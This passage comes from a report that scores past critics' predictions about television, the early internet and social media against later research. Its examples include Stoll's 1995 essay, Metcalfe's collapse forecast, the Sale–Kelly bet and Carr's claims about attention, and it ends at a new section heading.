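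Winn was therefore right that it matters what children would otherwise be doing, but wrong that television must harm them whatever the program or family. Her claim about children's skills gets "occurred in weaker form" because researchers found the harm only in some countries and groups. A stricter grader could choose "unresolved", since none of these studies measured the effect of 1970s television on American children. Her claim that television does harm whatever people watch, which Mander also made, gets "did not occur" for test scores, because harm from the technology itself should have appeared in the American data too.

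### Voting, clubs and trust

Television's early supporters expected it to improve democracy. In 1960 Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, predicted an "infinite broadening of the democratic process". Turnout fell instead, even though education and incomes rose and states removed many legal barriers to registration.

Gentzkow estimates that television reduced turnout in an average county by 2 percent per decade in off-year elections, when Americans vote for Congress but not for president. That would account for half of the off-year decline since the 1950s. The estimated effect in presidential years would account for about a quarter of the decline, but it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

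The likely reason is that people lost a source of local news. Newspaper reading and radio listening dropped sharply when television arrived, and television gave little coverage to congressional races. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Gentzkow also found that off-year turnout fell more where one television market covered many congressional districts, as expected if its stations could give each race little time. Radio, which carried more political coverage, seems to have raised turnout in the 1930s, perhaps partly because people could listen while reading a newspaper.

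This partly supports Postman's claim that people who swap print for television will know less about public affairs. The verdict is "occurred in weaker form", because forgetting a congressional candidate's name is a small loss compared with the collapse of serious public discussion he described.

Putnam's argument was mainly about joining groups, and Olken tested it directly in more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. The villages averaged 179 groups each, including neighborhood associations, religious study groups and savings clubs. Each additional television channel a village could receive was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio, split evenly between the two. It was also associated with about 7 percent fewer groups, or around 12 fewer in an average village, and the typical adult took part in 4 percent fewer kinds of activity. People in villages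 with better reception also reported less trust in others.

Good television reception tends to come with good radio reception, so Olken could not separate their effects. But a second test, based on the spread of private television across Indonesia after 1993, gave similar results. Each new channel lowered the chance that a person took part in any social organization over three months by 2.4 percentage points.

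Putnam had also argued, in earlier work, that places with weaker civic life get worse government. Olken could test this unusually well because all the villages were building roads with public money and held open meetings to plan and monitor the work. Where television reception was better, fewer people came to the meetings. But just as many people spoke, villagers were no less likely to discuss corruption, and officials did not steal more of the money. Olken advises caution about this result because television might also affect village government in other ways.

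Putnam's claim that television reduces group membership and trust is scored as "occurred". His larger claim, that television accounts for much of the American decline, is unresolved. Gentzkow's figures make that claim plausible for voting, but Olken points out that detailed data on membership of American groups in the 1950s and earlier are scarce, so nobody has done the same calculation for clubs and associations.

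### Did entertainment change how people voted?

Berlusconi entered politics shortly before the Italian election of March 1994. Durante and colleagues found that his party, Forza Italia, did about one percentage point better in municipalities that had received his television network, Mediaset, before 1985 than in similar ones that got it later. The party won about 21 percent of the national vote. Nearly every Italian could receive the network by 1990, so the difference came from a few extra years of entertainment in the early 1980s. It lasted for five elections, until 2008.

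The effect was close to ten points among people who first had access to Mediaset before age 10 or after age 55, but apparently for different reasons. The children grew up to score lower on tests, take less interest in politics, and be less likely to join voluntary associations. Berlusconi's party was most popular among less educated and less engaged voters, and he used simpler language than other party leaders. The older viewers grew attached to the channels and kept watching when Mediaset introduced news programs, which favored Berlusconi.

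The 2013 election makes it less likely that the younger group merely liked the man who owned their favorite channels. By then, Berlusconi's party no longer did better in places with early access, but the Five Star Movement did. This was a new anti-establishment party led by the former comedian Beppe Grillo, who did not own the network.

Postman's claim that voters would favor entertainers rates "occurred in weaker form". The effect was real, but one point is far less than the transformation of politics he described. The cause also differs from his account, since Italian voters changed after watching soap operas and quiz shows, the kind of television he considered harmless.

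Berlusconi's coalition lost the elections of 1996 and 2006, so Italy hardly fits Mander's prediction of autocratic rule, though he might have cited the older viewers as proof that one owner can influence an audience. Whether television makes people easier to rule remains unresolved, since one democracy can't settle it.

### The dispute about violence

Many people claimed that violent programs would make children violent. In 1982 Karen Hennigan and colleagues used the licensing freeze to compare crime in American cities and states that got television early or late. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, but nonviolent theft increased.

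A decade later the psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall reached the much more alarming conclusion that television increased homicide. Homicide rates among white people had roughly doubled in the United States and Canada in the decades after television arrived, but had not risen in South Africa, which had no television until the mid-1970s. Other researchers replied that several rich countries had adopted television without a similar increase. American homicide then fell by more than 40 percent during the 1990s, even though people watched as much television as ever.

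The evidence linking televised violence to milder aggression is stronger than the evidence linking it to violent crime. A 2003 study by Rowell Huesmann and colleagues followed children for about 15 years and found that those who watched more violent programs were more aggressive as adults. The researchers controlled for early aggression and family background, but sceptics think other differences between the children could still explain the result. Whether televised violence raises violent crime remains unresolved.

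| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television is commercially impossible | De Forest, 1926 | Adoption | No grade, later collections only |
| No affordable home sets within 5 years | De Forest, 1928 | Adoption | Occurred |
| Very likely none within 25 years | De Forest, 1928 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| It will be an industry within 5 years | Sarnoff, about 1928 | Adoption | Did not occur |
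| Viewers will tire of it | Zanuck, 1946? | Adoption | No grade, source unknown |
| Set ownership will not grow much | *Fortune*, 1951 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Its inroads will be brief | Warner, 1952 | Adoption | Did not occur |
| It weakens children's verbal and thinking skills | Winn | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| It does harm whatever people watch | Winn, Mander | Harm | Did not occur, for test scores |
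| It prepares people for autocratic rule | Mander | Harm | Unresolved |
| People who swap print for it know less about public affairs | Postman | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| Voters will favor politicians who entertain | Postman | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| It reduces group membership and trust | Putnam | Harm | Occurred |
| It accounts for much of America's civic decline | Putnam | Harm | Unresolved |
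| Violent programs raise violent crime | Various | Harm | Unresolved |

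## What did the internet's early critics get right and wrong?

Most of the internet predictions that Book and Frontani collected came from people with a stake in the internet's success. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, was an exception. In a *Newsweek* essay of February 1995, he doubted that people would shop, read books or follow the news online, and warned that the internet misled and isolated its users. Television's doubters and alarmists had mostly been different people, so Stoll's essay is a rare chance to score one author's claims about both adoption and harm.

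Stoll's essay, whose original headline began "The Internet? Bah!" according to Elon University, was a response to enthusiasts who promised virtual communities and electronic town meetings, so most of his forecasts contradict one of theirs. He didn't predict that the internet would fail, though the essay often circulates as if he did. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* introduces it with a line attributed to Stoll about hardware and software topping out in the mid-90s, but the line doesn't appear in the full text printed below it.

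### Shopping, newspapers and books

Stoll mocked the idea that people would order goods and airline tickets over the network and that stores would become obsolete. He wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. According to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), Americans spent $340.2 billion online in the second quarter of 2026, or 17.1 percent of all retail sales. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) puts the third-quarter share at nearly 18 percent. Stoll was wrong to doubt online shopping but right that stores would survive, since more than four-fifths of retail spending still happens offline.

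He also wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper", but online news has done so for most Americans. *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 59 percent of adults often got news on digital devices, 6 percent often got it from printed newspapers or magazines, and 43 percent never used print for news. In many cases the replacement is the newspaper's own website. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults access local daily newspapers* shows that 68 percent of people who followed a local daily in 2025 did so mainly online, up from 43 percent in 2018. Stoll was arguing that people would not want to read the news on a screen, so his forecast was wrong even if newspapers have survived online.

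Stoll did somewhat better on books. He called reading one from a disc "an unpleasant chore". To Negroponte's forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers straight over the internet, he replied, "Uh, sure." In October 2025, 31 percent of American adults had read an e-book in the past year and 64 percent had read a printed book, according to Pew Research Center's *Book reading habits in the U.S. vary by education, age and other factors*. By those figures his doubt was wrong, because nearly a third of adults is a large market. He was right about electronic books if "soon" meant within ten years, because few people bought them before Amazon introduced the Kindle in 2007.

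Stoll correctly predicted that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher, and American public schools employ more teachers now than in 1995. His claim that no network would "change the way government works" is too vague to grade. Most Americans now file their taxes electronically, but he probably meant that networks would not make government more democratic.

His mistaken forecasts rested on limits of 1995 equipment that engineers later removed. Screens were unpleasant to read, nobody could carry a laptop to the beach, and he knew of no trustworthy way to send money online. His forecasts about stores and teachers depended more on what people like and need, and they have held up.

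Stoll's book *Silicon Snake Oil*, published the same year, contains worse errors. He wrote that his telephone would not merge with his computer, and that video-on-demand would "remain a dream". But The 1995 Blog's *Prediction of the year, 1995* (2015) picked those lines because they were so wrong. Some of his less famous remarks hold up. He told Maclean's, the Canadian magazine, that within ten years somebody would figure out how to charge for information on the internet. By 2005 *The Wall Street Journal* was selling online subscriptions and Apple was selling songs. Neither set of examples shows how the whole book would score.

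Years later, Stoll wrote that few of his "many mistakes, flubs, and howlers" had been as public as the essay. He said he had been trying to counter widespread commentary that the internet would solve everyone's problems, and that he now reminds himself he might be wrong. He apologized for the whole essay, without separating its forecasts about use from its warnings.

### Metcalfe's collapse and Krugman's fax machine

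Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking technology, predicted in his *InfoWorld* column of December 4, 1995, that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. Elon University reports that he gave 11 reasons, including that flat-rate pricing could not pay for the capacity that growth would require and that video would either fail to work or overload the network. His forecast was mainly a capability claim, about whether the network could carry the traffic, but it also implied that use would stop growing.

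The verdict on Metcalfe's forecast of an internet collapse is "did not occur". In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network engineers that the internet had not suffered a "gigalapse", which he defined as a billion user-hours lost in a single outage. The largest outage of 1996, at America Online, lost 118 million, about an eighth of that. Metcalfe had promised to eat his column if he was wrong, and in April 1997 he blended it with water and swallowed it in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference.

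A gigalapse was also an odd measure of collapse, because the threshold stays the same as the number of users grows. Facebook and its sister services went down for about six hours in October 2021. With more than three billion users, that outage amounted to many gigalapses, but the rest of the internet kept working.

Metcalfe told the engineers that "we were lucky" and that he stood by his story. He later described the forecast in his 1995 column as milder than it was. South China Morning Post's *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse* quotes him as saying he had predicted that the internet would slow down and break down occasionally, and he considered himself almost right.

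The economist Paul Krugman made separate forecasts about the internet's use and its economic effect, though people usually quote them together. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998) wrote that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also wrote that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

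The forecast about use failed badly. Fewer than 200 million people worldwide were online in 1998, and about a billion were by 2005.

In a newsletter written 25 years later, Krugman admitted he was wrong about the internet petering out but defended his economic forecast, arguing that the productivity figures supported the sceptics. Information technology gave growth a modest boost between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, but no lasting boom followed. Official figures miss some benefits, such as free music on YouTube, but he points out that they also missed many benefits of earlier inventions. He suggests that washing machines may have made as much difference as broadband. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives him zero for predicting that the internet would peter out and treats his economic forecast as the more interesting one.

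This defends a milder claim than the one he made. The internet could fall well short of an economic revolution and still matter far more than the fax machine, which economists don't credit with any visible boost to growth. Krugman himself says the boost from information technology was still under way around 2005, the year he named in his forecast. The comparison with the fax machine is therefore scored as "did not occur", although the view that the internet would not transform productivity has held up well.

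In his economic forecast, Krugman denied a benefit, which is a claim about neither adoption nor harm. Counting it as a failed warning would make the critics' record on harm look worse than it was.

Econlib (2010) reports that most of the other forecasts in the same article failed. Productivity growth did not fall, and inflation did not pass 4 percent, but Krugman was right that raw materials would become more expensive. The article was about the over-optimism of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list. He thought only about a third of the list's "very likely" innovations had arrived, a lower count than that of Albright's panel.

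### Unedited information and harassment

Stoll's warnings of harm mostly described what he already saw. Without editors, reviewers or critics, he wrote, the internet had become "a wasteland of unfiltered data", and users could not tell what was worth reading. He had spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found an eighth grader's biography, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. He gets little credit for foresight, although it was not yet clear whether the problem would last.

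The problem of unreliable information online did last, at least in part. In 2002 Gunther Eysenbach and colleagues reviewed 79 studies of health information on the web, 70 percent of which had concluded that quality was a problem. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler later tracked what Americans read online around the 2016 election. About 44 percent visited at least one untrustworthy website, but such sites supplied only about 6 percent of the news articles people read.

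Volunteers also turned out to be better editors than Stoll expected. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to check entries on 42 science topics in both Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four errors per entry in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. Stoll's claim that unedited information would leave readers unable to find anything reliable gets a score of "occurred in weaker form".

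He was more clearly right about abuse. In 1995 he found "harassment, and anonymous threats" in online forums, and in a 2020 Pew survey, 41 percent of American adults said they had experienced some kind of online harassment. The verdict is "occurred", but he was describing something already under way, as Charles II was when he complained about coffee-house gossip.

### Did the internet isolate people?

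Stoll's last warning was that computers and networks "isolate us from one another". Three years later, *Internet paradox* (1998) seemed to prove him right. The psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

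Like comparisons of heavy and light television viewers, this comparison can't establish cause and effect by itself. But the researchers measured each person's well-being before and after, which makes it less likely that lonely people had simply chosen to spend more time online.

In a follow-up study, *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) found that most of the harm had disappeared. They surveyed the original families again in February 1998, two to three years after most had gone online. Greater internet use had been associated with an increase in depressive symptoms in the first period, but it was associated with a decrease in the second. The link with loneliness also disappeared. Only stress still increased with use.

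Kiesler and colleagues also tried to run an experiment. They recruited 446 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, then offered free internet service to a random half of the households that had bought computers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 84 percent of the households without the free service had gone online anyway, against 94 percent of those with it. The internet had spread so fast that the two groups were too similar for a proper test of its harms, so the researchers went back to comparing heavier and lighter users.

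In this second sample, heavier users generally did better. They saw friends and family in person slightly more (β = 0.09, where β is the estimated change in the outcome as internet use rises) and trusted people slightly more (β = 0.07). Their knowledge of national events did not change, but their knowledge of the Pittsburgh area fell very slightly (β = −0.03). The benefits went mainly to outgoing people. Introverts who used the internet more became lonelier and lost self-esteem.

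The samples probably differed in part because few of the original families' friends were online in 1995, so time on the internet was time away from those friends. By 1998 many more friends had email. But the original families had also gained experience, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Later research found at most a weak link between internet use and lower psychological well-being. In 2010 Chiungjung Huang combined 40 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.05, which means internet use accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in well-being.

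The claim that internet use makes people lonely and depressed is unresolved. The early harm may have been real but temporary, caused by going online before one's friends did, and the finding about introverts needs a better test. Stoll's claim about isolation is scored "did not occur" for contact with friends and family, because neither the second Pittsburgh sample nor later studies of home broadband found a decline. Claims about smartphones and teenagers' mental health need separate evidence.

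### Community life and voting

Richard Sclove, founder of the Loka Institute, which promotes public involvement in science policy, worried about communities rather than lonely individuals. In *Democracy and Technology* (1995), he described the Spanish village of Ibieca, where families got running water and later washing machines. Women no longer met at the village washbasin, a loss to village life that nobody had chosen.

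Sclove saw the same danger in electronic shopping, and illustrated it with a Wal-Mart on the edge of a town. If half the residents do a third of their shopping there, downtown stores lose about 17 percent of their sales (1/2 × 1/3), even though everyone still shops downtown and wants it to thrive. Some stores close, and the town center becomes less attractive even to people who never went to Wal-Mart. Online shopping now accounts for about the same share of American retail sales, although not all of those sales came from small local stores.

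Online retail has hurt some local businesses. Sudheer Chava and colleagues found that as a major online retailer opened warehouses across the United States, the income of store workers in nearby counties fell by 2.4 percent. But a town can lose stores without losing its clubs, so testing Sclove's larger claim requires evidence about civic life.

British telephone lines provide some evidence of how faster internet affected civic and social life. Broadband over copper wire is slower farther from the local exchange. Engineers chose the exchange sites decades before the internet existed, so people who live near one got faster connections largely by accident. In 2022 Andrea Geraci and colleagues reported that being 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange reduced involvement in political parties by 19 percent and volunteering by about 10 percent. Contact with family and friends did not change significantly.

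The result was different in Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company gave parts of East Germany fiber-optic lines that later turned out to be incompatible with ordinary broadband, so those areas went without it for years. Using this accident, Stefan Bauernschuster and colleagues found no sign that people with broadband had a poorer social life, and on some measures it was richer. Olken's Indonesian villages, by contrast, lost social groups when television reception improved. Because the harm appears in some countries and not others, Sclove's claim gets the same verdict as Winn's claim about television, "occurred in weaker form".

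Studies of voting also disagree. In Germany, Oliver Falck and colleagues found that broadband slightly reduced turnout. In Italy, Filipe Campante and colleagues found that turnout in national elections fell as broadband spread before 2008, but that the effect had reversed by 2013, when the Five Star Movement was recruiting supporters online. The Italian reversal suggests that the same technology can affect turnout differently depending on how politicians use it, which is hard for any critic to forecast.

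### Sunstein and the "Daily Me"

Negroponte called his personalized newspaper the "Daily Me". In *Republic.com* (2001), the law professor Cass Sunstein treated the same idea as a danger to democracy. He argued that people who choose all their own news will hear mostly from their own side, and that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme. He described this as a risk rather than a certainty, but his argument yields two testable claims: internet users will separate into like-minded audiences, and Americans will become more polarized as a result.

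Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the first claim in a 2011 study of where Americans got their news. They calculated the share of each news site's visitors who were conservative. The average conservative used sites whose visitors were 60.6 percent conservative, and the average liberal used sites whose visitors were 53.1 percent conservative. The 7.5-point difference measures how separate the audiences were. It would be 100 if conservatives and liberals never visited the same site, and 0 if both groups used the same mix of sites.

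Broadcast television news scored 1.8 on this measure, national newspapers 10.4, and people's circles of trusted friends about 30. The internet's news audience was therefore somewhat more divided than that of television news but less divided than that of national newspapers. Sunstein's first claim gets "occurred in weaker form", since the internet divided audiences more than the television news most people had watched, but far less than the "Daily Me" would have. These data predate most recommendation feeds.

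Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues tested the second claim using differences in American states' rules for laying cable, which made broadband cheaper to build in some states than in others. Better access increased hostility between supporters of the two parties. If every state had adopted the loosest rules, hostility would have been about two percentage points higher.

That is much too small to explain the growth of American polarization. In 2017 Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro found that eight of nine measures of polarization had risen more among people over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, who used the internet far more. The internet might have affected older people indirectly, for instance by changing what television covered, but it can hardly have been the main direct cause. The second claim also gets "occurred in weaker form".

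The internet's effect on trust in government is harder to call a harm. Sergei Guriev and colleagues studied the arrival of fast mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of governments fell as it spread, but only where the internet was uncensored. People also became more aware of corruption, and the effect was stronger where there was real corruption, so some of the lost trust had probably been undeserved.

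In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed 496 studies of digital media and politics. Political participation and knowledge mostly rose with digital media use, but so did distrust, populism and polarization. Most of the studies were correlational, and many concerned social media, so the review provides little evidence on whether the web alone had these effects.

### A harm that Stoll's forecast ruled out

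The best evidence of political damage from the early web concerns local newspapers. Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, reached different American cities at different times between 1995 and 2009. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin compared newspapers that depended heavily on classified advertising with those that didn't, before and after Craigslist arrived. The dependent papers cut staff, especially editors who covered politics, and printed less political news. Some people stopped reading them and did not make up for the lost news elsewhere. Voters in those places became more likely to choose the same party for every office. Gentzkow had found something similar when television drew Americans away from newspapers that covered local races.

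Stoll missed this hazard, even though he valued editors and newspapers, because he was wrong about adoption. He had told readers that no online service would replace their daily paper, so he had no reason to ask what would happen if one did.

### The bet between Kirkpatrick Sale and Kevin Kelly

Almost none of these critics said in advance what would prove them wrong. Kirkpatrick Sale did, although he hadn't planned to. Sale, a historian who called himself an heir of the Luddites, had smashed a computer with a sledgehammer in public. He had just published a book predicting that industrial society would collapse "within not more than a few decades", according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021). Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, interviewed him in 1995 and pressed him for a date, and Sale settled on 2020.

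Kelly then asked how anyone would know, and Sale named three disasters. The first was an economic collapse that would leave the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless and would be many times worse than the Depression. The second was a rebellion of the poor against the rich, both within countries and between them. The third was environmental catastrophe. He suggested, for example, that the ozone hole might make Australia unlivable and that new diseases might do the same to Africa from the Sahara south.

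Kelly, who had brought a check for $1,000, bet Sale that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of the three disasters. The Lowdown Blog's *Has Tech Destroyed Society* (2021), a repost of Steven Levy's *Wired* article on the bet, says that Sale had barely $1,000 in the bank but thought the money would be worth much less by 2020. The stake is therefore a poor guide to Sale's confidence. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held the checks and later agreed to act as judge.

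*Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) reprints the decision Patrick announced on December 31, 2020. Patrick gave the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and a record hurricane season. Kelly easily won the economic round because the main currencies were sound and American share prices were near a record even during the pandemic. Patrick called the conflict between rich and poor a toss-up "with an edge to Kirk [Sale]", pointing to terrorism, riots and armed Trump supporters. He called the overall result "a squeaker", but Kelly won because the bet required all three disasters to converge.

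Sale refused to accept this. According to Levy, he argued that events had brought the world much closer to his prediction than to Kelly's, so nobody could say that Kelly had won. This was not entirely consistent with a book, quoted by a commenter at Boing Boing, in which Sale had already written "So let me just admit that I was wrong". Kelly offered to bet $2,000 on the next 25 years, but Sale did not take the bet.

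The bet's wording gave Sale a real argument. Kelly had bet that the world would not be even close to disaster, so Sale needed to show only that it was close. Kelly later called "close" a poor choice of word because it was completely arbitrary. But Sale had said the collapse would happen by 2020, and a worsening trend doesn't satisfy that prediction. Rad Geek People's Daily (2021), a blog, complains that Patrick was too generous and that the answer to the questions about the economy and about rebellion was simply no.

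The grading rules used here give the same result. No major currency collapsed, no society's poorest fifth rebelled, and Australia and Africa remained livable. Sale's vaguer prediction of "environmental catastrophes on a significant scale" gets no grade, because Patrick thought it had nearly come true, Kelly called it half true, and neither reading is unreasonable.

Sale's forecast that ozone loss would empty Australia by 2020 would have been wrong even without the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals responsible. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty and found that it would have lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and two-thirds by 2065. The danger was real, but a 17 percent loss would have been too small to empty Australia.

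Requiring all three disasters also made the bet harder for Sale to win than it looked. If he had thought each one 80 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Even a win would not have shown that technology caused the disasters. Patrick noticed this problem, and blamed the environmental damage on older industries far more than on computers.

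| Claim | Who made it | Kind | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People will not shop online | Stoll | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Stores will not become obsolete | Stoll | Adoption | Occurred |
| No online service will replace the daily newspaper | Stoll | Adoption | Did not occur |
| People will not buy books over the internet | Stoll | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Computers will not replace teachers | Stoll | Adoption | Occurred |
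| Networks will not change how government works | Stoll | Unclear | No grade, too vague |
| Unedited information leaves readers unable to find what is reliable | Stoll | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| Users face harassment and threats | Stoll | Harm | Occurred, but already under way |
| Networks isolate people from one another | Stoll | Harm | Did not occur, for friends and family |
| The internet will collapse in 1996 | Metcalfe | Capability | Did not occur |
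| The internet's growth will slow drastically | Krugman | Adoption | Did not occur |
| Its economic impact will be no greater than the fax machine's | Krugman | Denied benefit | Did not occur |
| Internet use makes people lonely and depressed | Kraut and colleagues | Harm | Unresolved |
| Electronic networks weaken local communities | Sclove | Conditional harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| People will hear mostly from their own side | Sunstein | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
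| The internet will polarize Americans | Sunstein | Harm | Occurred in weaker form |
| The world's main currencies will be worthless by 2020 | Sale | Harm | Did not occur |
| The poor will rise in rebellion by 2020 | Sale | Harm | Did not occur |
| Australia and much of Africa will be unlivable by 2020 | Sale | Harm | Did not occur |
| There will be significant environmental catastrophes by 2020 | Sale | Harm | No grade, too vague |

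## What did critics of social media and smartphones get right and wrong?

Most doubts about television and the early internet were loosely worded, but two forecasts about smartphones and social media included numbers. In 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, predicted that Apple would probably get 2 or 3 percent of the phone market. In 2014 two Princeton engineers calculated that Facebook would lose about 80 percent of its users by 2017. Other people gave the best-known warnings of harm, and evidence on those warnings is still emerging.

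### Ballmer and the iPhone

Two months before the iPhone went on sale, Ballmer saw "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". He said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60 to 80 percent of the 1.3 billion phones sold than on the 2 or 3 percent that Apple might get, though he acknowledged that Apple might make a lot of money. Fortune's *Dumb iPhone predictions* (2008) dates the remark to April 30, 2007. The technology blogger Gruber (2007) posted it within weeks, from an on-stage interview with a *USA Today* journalist, so the wording doesn't depend on Fortune's later collection.

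Ballmer's figure referred to all phones, not just smartphones. According to the research firm Gartner, Apple sold between 2 and 3 percent of the world's phones in 2009 and 2010, 5 percent in 2011 and about 10 percent in 2014. His figure was therefore right for a while, but his "no chance" forecast had no time limit, so the verdict is "did not occur". Microsoft ended up with roughly the share he had expected Apple to get. MacDailyNews' *The rise and fall of Windows Mobile under outgoing CEO Steve Ballmer* (2013) quotes a press report that put Microsoft's software on 3.7 percent of smartphones.

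Ballmer was talking down a competitor, as Jack Warner had done with television, but he also thought $500 was too much for a phone. Apple cut the price by $200 within ten weeks of the launch, and phone companies later spread the cost over monthly bills. Ballmer said in 2016 that spreading the cost was the innovation he had missed. Like Stoll's doubts about reading on a screen, his forecast depended on a condition that other people could change.

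*Fortune*'s list also includes an editor who called the iPhone a "temporary novelty" and a columnist who expected unspectacular sales, but it leaves out the reviewers who got it right.

### The model that killed off Facebook

Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a social network like catching a disease. People join because their friends have joined, and they leave because their friends have left. Their model has three equations:

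dS/dt = −βIS/N

dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N

dR/dt = νIR/N

S is the number of people who might join, I is the number of users, and R is the number who have left or refuse to join. N is the total, β sets how fast people join, and ν sets how fast they leave. Users in this model leave only through contact with people who have already left, whereas patients in the standard disease model recover at a fixed rate.

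Cannarella and Spechler had no figures for how many people were active on each network, so they used Google searches. They assumed that the weekly number of searches for "Facebook" was proportional to I, and used a computer to find the starting values and rates that best matched the search data. They first tried this on MySpace, an earlier network that had already risen and collapsed. Their version fitted the MySpace search data with 75 percent less squared error than the standard disease model.

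The best-fitting curve for Facebook showed the network shrinking to a fifth of its peak around the end of 2014. Curves that fitted almost as well reached that point between July 2014 and February 2016. The paper's conclusion gives a later range, 2015 to 2017, and the latest date is the fairest one to grade. Facebook reported 1.23 billion monthly users at the end of 2013, so an 80 percent loss would have left about 250 million. It reported 2.13 billion at the end of 2017, so the forecast's grade is "did not occur".

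The weakest step was inferring the number of users from the number of searches. People who type "Facebook" into Google are usually trying to reach the site on a computer, and they don't need to search if they use the phone app. By the end of 2013, 945 million of Facebook's monthly users were opening it on mobile devices at least some of the time, so searches could easily fall while use grew.

The engineers also adjusted the data. Searches for "Facebook" had jumped by about 20 percent in one week of October 2012. The engineers attributed the jump to a change at Google and multiplied all later figures by 0.804. This may have been reasonable, but it lowered the figures for the months that determined the forecast. They acknowledged that without the data after 2012, the model would also allow Facebook to stay the same size indefinitely.

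In the model, if R starts above zero, it grows until no users are left. Every network therefore eventually loses all its users, as Cannarella and Spechler noted, and better data could only have changed the predicted date. Facebook's data scientists mocked this kind of extrapolation by using similar methods to predict that Princeton would have no students by 2021.

The idea that people follow their friends out of a network was plausible. In Pew surveys, 71 percent of American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15 and only 32 percent did in 2022. But many of them moved to Instagram, which the same company owns, and Facebook gained more users elsewhere than it lost.

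Some doubters were right about adoption. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) looks back at surveys in which technology experts predicted what life would be like in 2020. Some expected virtual reality to be mainstream by then. Susan Mernit, a former Yahoo executive, wrote in 2007–08 that it appealed to geeks and gamers but was "too far out of the mainstream" for many Americans. Her doubt, which is much less famous than Ballmer's, is graded "occurred" because virtual reality was still a minority interest in 2020.

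### Carr on attention

In "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" (*The Atlantic*, 2008) and his book *The Shallows* (2010), the writer Nicholas Carr argued that the internet damages concentration. Links, alerts and easy searching encourage people to skim, and he thought habitual skimming makes the brain gradually lose its ability to read deeply. Carr did not quantify the loss, but he presented it as a general change in how people think.

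Most technology experts surveyed at the time disagreed with Carr. In a 2009–10 survey by Elon University and the Pew Research Center, 81 percent chose a scenario in which the internet had made people smarter by 2020 and Carr was wrong, while 16 percent chose the one in which he was right. The experts had volunteered, so they may not represent their field. The wording was also unfair to Carr. The scenario on his side said that the internet might be lowering heavy users' IQs, but Carr said in his response to the survey that average IQ scores would not capture the effect.

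Carr told Elon in 2020 that later research, including work by the psychologist Adrian Ward, supported him. In 2017 Ward and colleagues gave about 500 people tests of memory and reasoning while their silenced phones lay on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. People whose phones were in another room did best. But when Ruiz Pardo and Minda repeated the experiment, they found no such effect.

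A 2025 experiment by Noah Castelo and colleagues gives Carr better support. They asked 467 smartphone users to block mobile internet for two weeks, though participants could still call, text and go online with a computer. Sustained attention improved about as much as it normally declines over ten years of aging. Many participants did not keep the block on the whole time, and all of them knew what the experiment was about, which may have made them try harder. The quick recovery also suggests that phones distract people while they have them, rather than permanently changing their brains.

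If the internet had badly damaged concentration in general, scores on concentration tests should have fallen. Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues collected results from a standard test taken between 1990 and 2021 and found that adults had improved moderately, while children had become faster but made more mistakes. A test that takes a few minutes may not measure the ability to stay with a long book, which was Carr's concern. The evidence on that ability is weaker. In 2018 Pablo Delgado and colleagues combined 54 studies and found that people understood texts slightly better on paper than on a screen.

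Carr's claim that being constantly online distracts people is rated "occurred in weaker form". His claim that it lastingly weakens their ability to concentrate is unresolved.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had published a rebuttal to Carr in 2009, later decided that both of them had focused on the wrong effects. He told Elon that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He thought futurists had treated the internet as a source of information when its main use was interaction between people. Elon concluded that experts had greatly underrated the effects on both intelligence and emotion. That conclusion rests on interviews with nine people, some of them longtime critics such as Carr. Still, the 2009–10 question offered no way to express a worry about emotion, even though Kraut and colleagues had reported in 1998 that they found loneliness and depression among new internet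 users.

### Pariser's filter bubble

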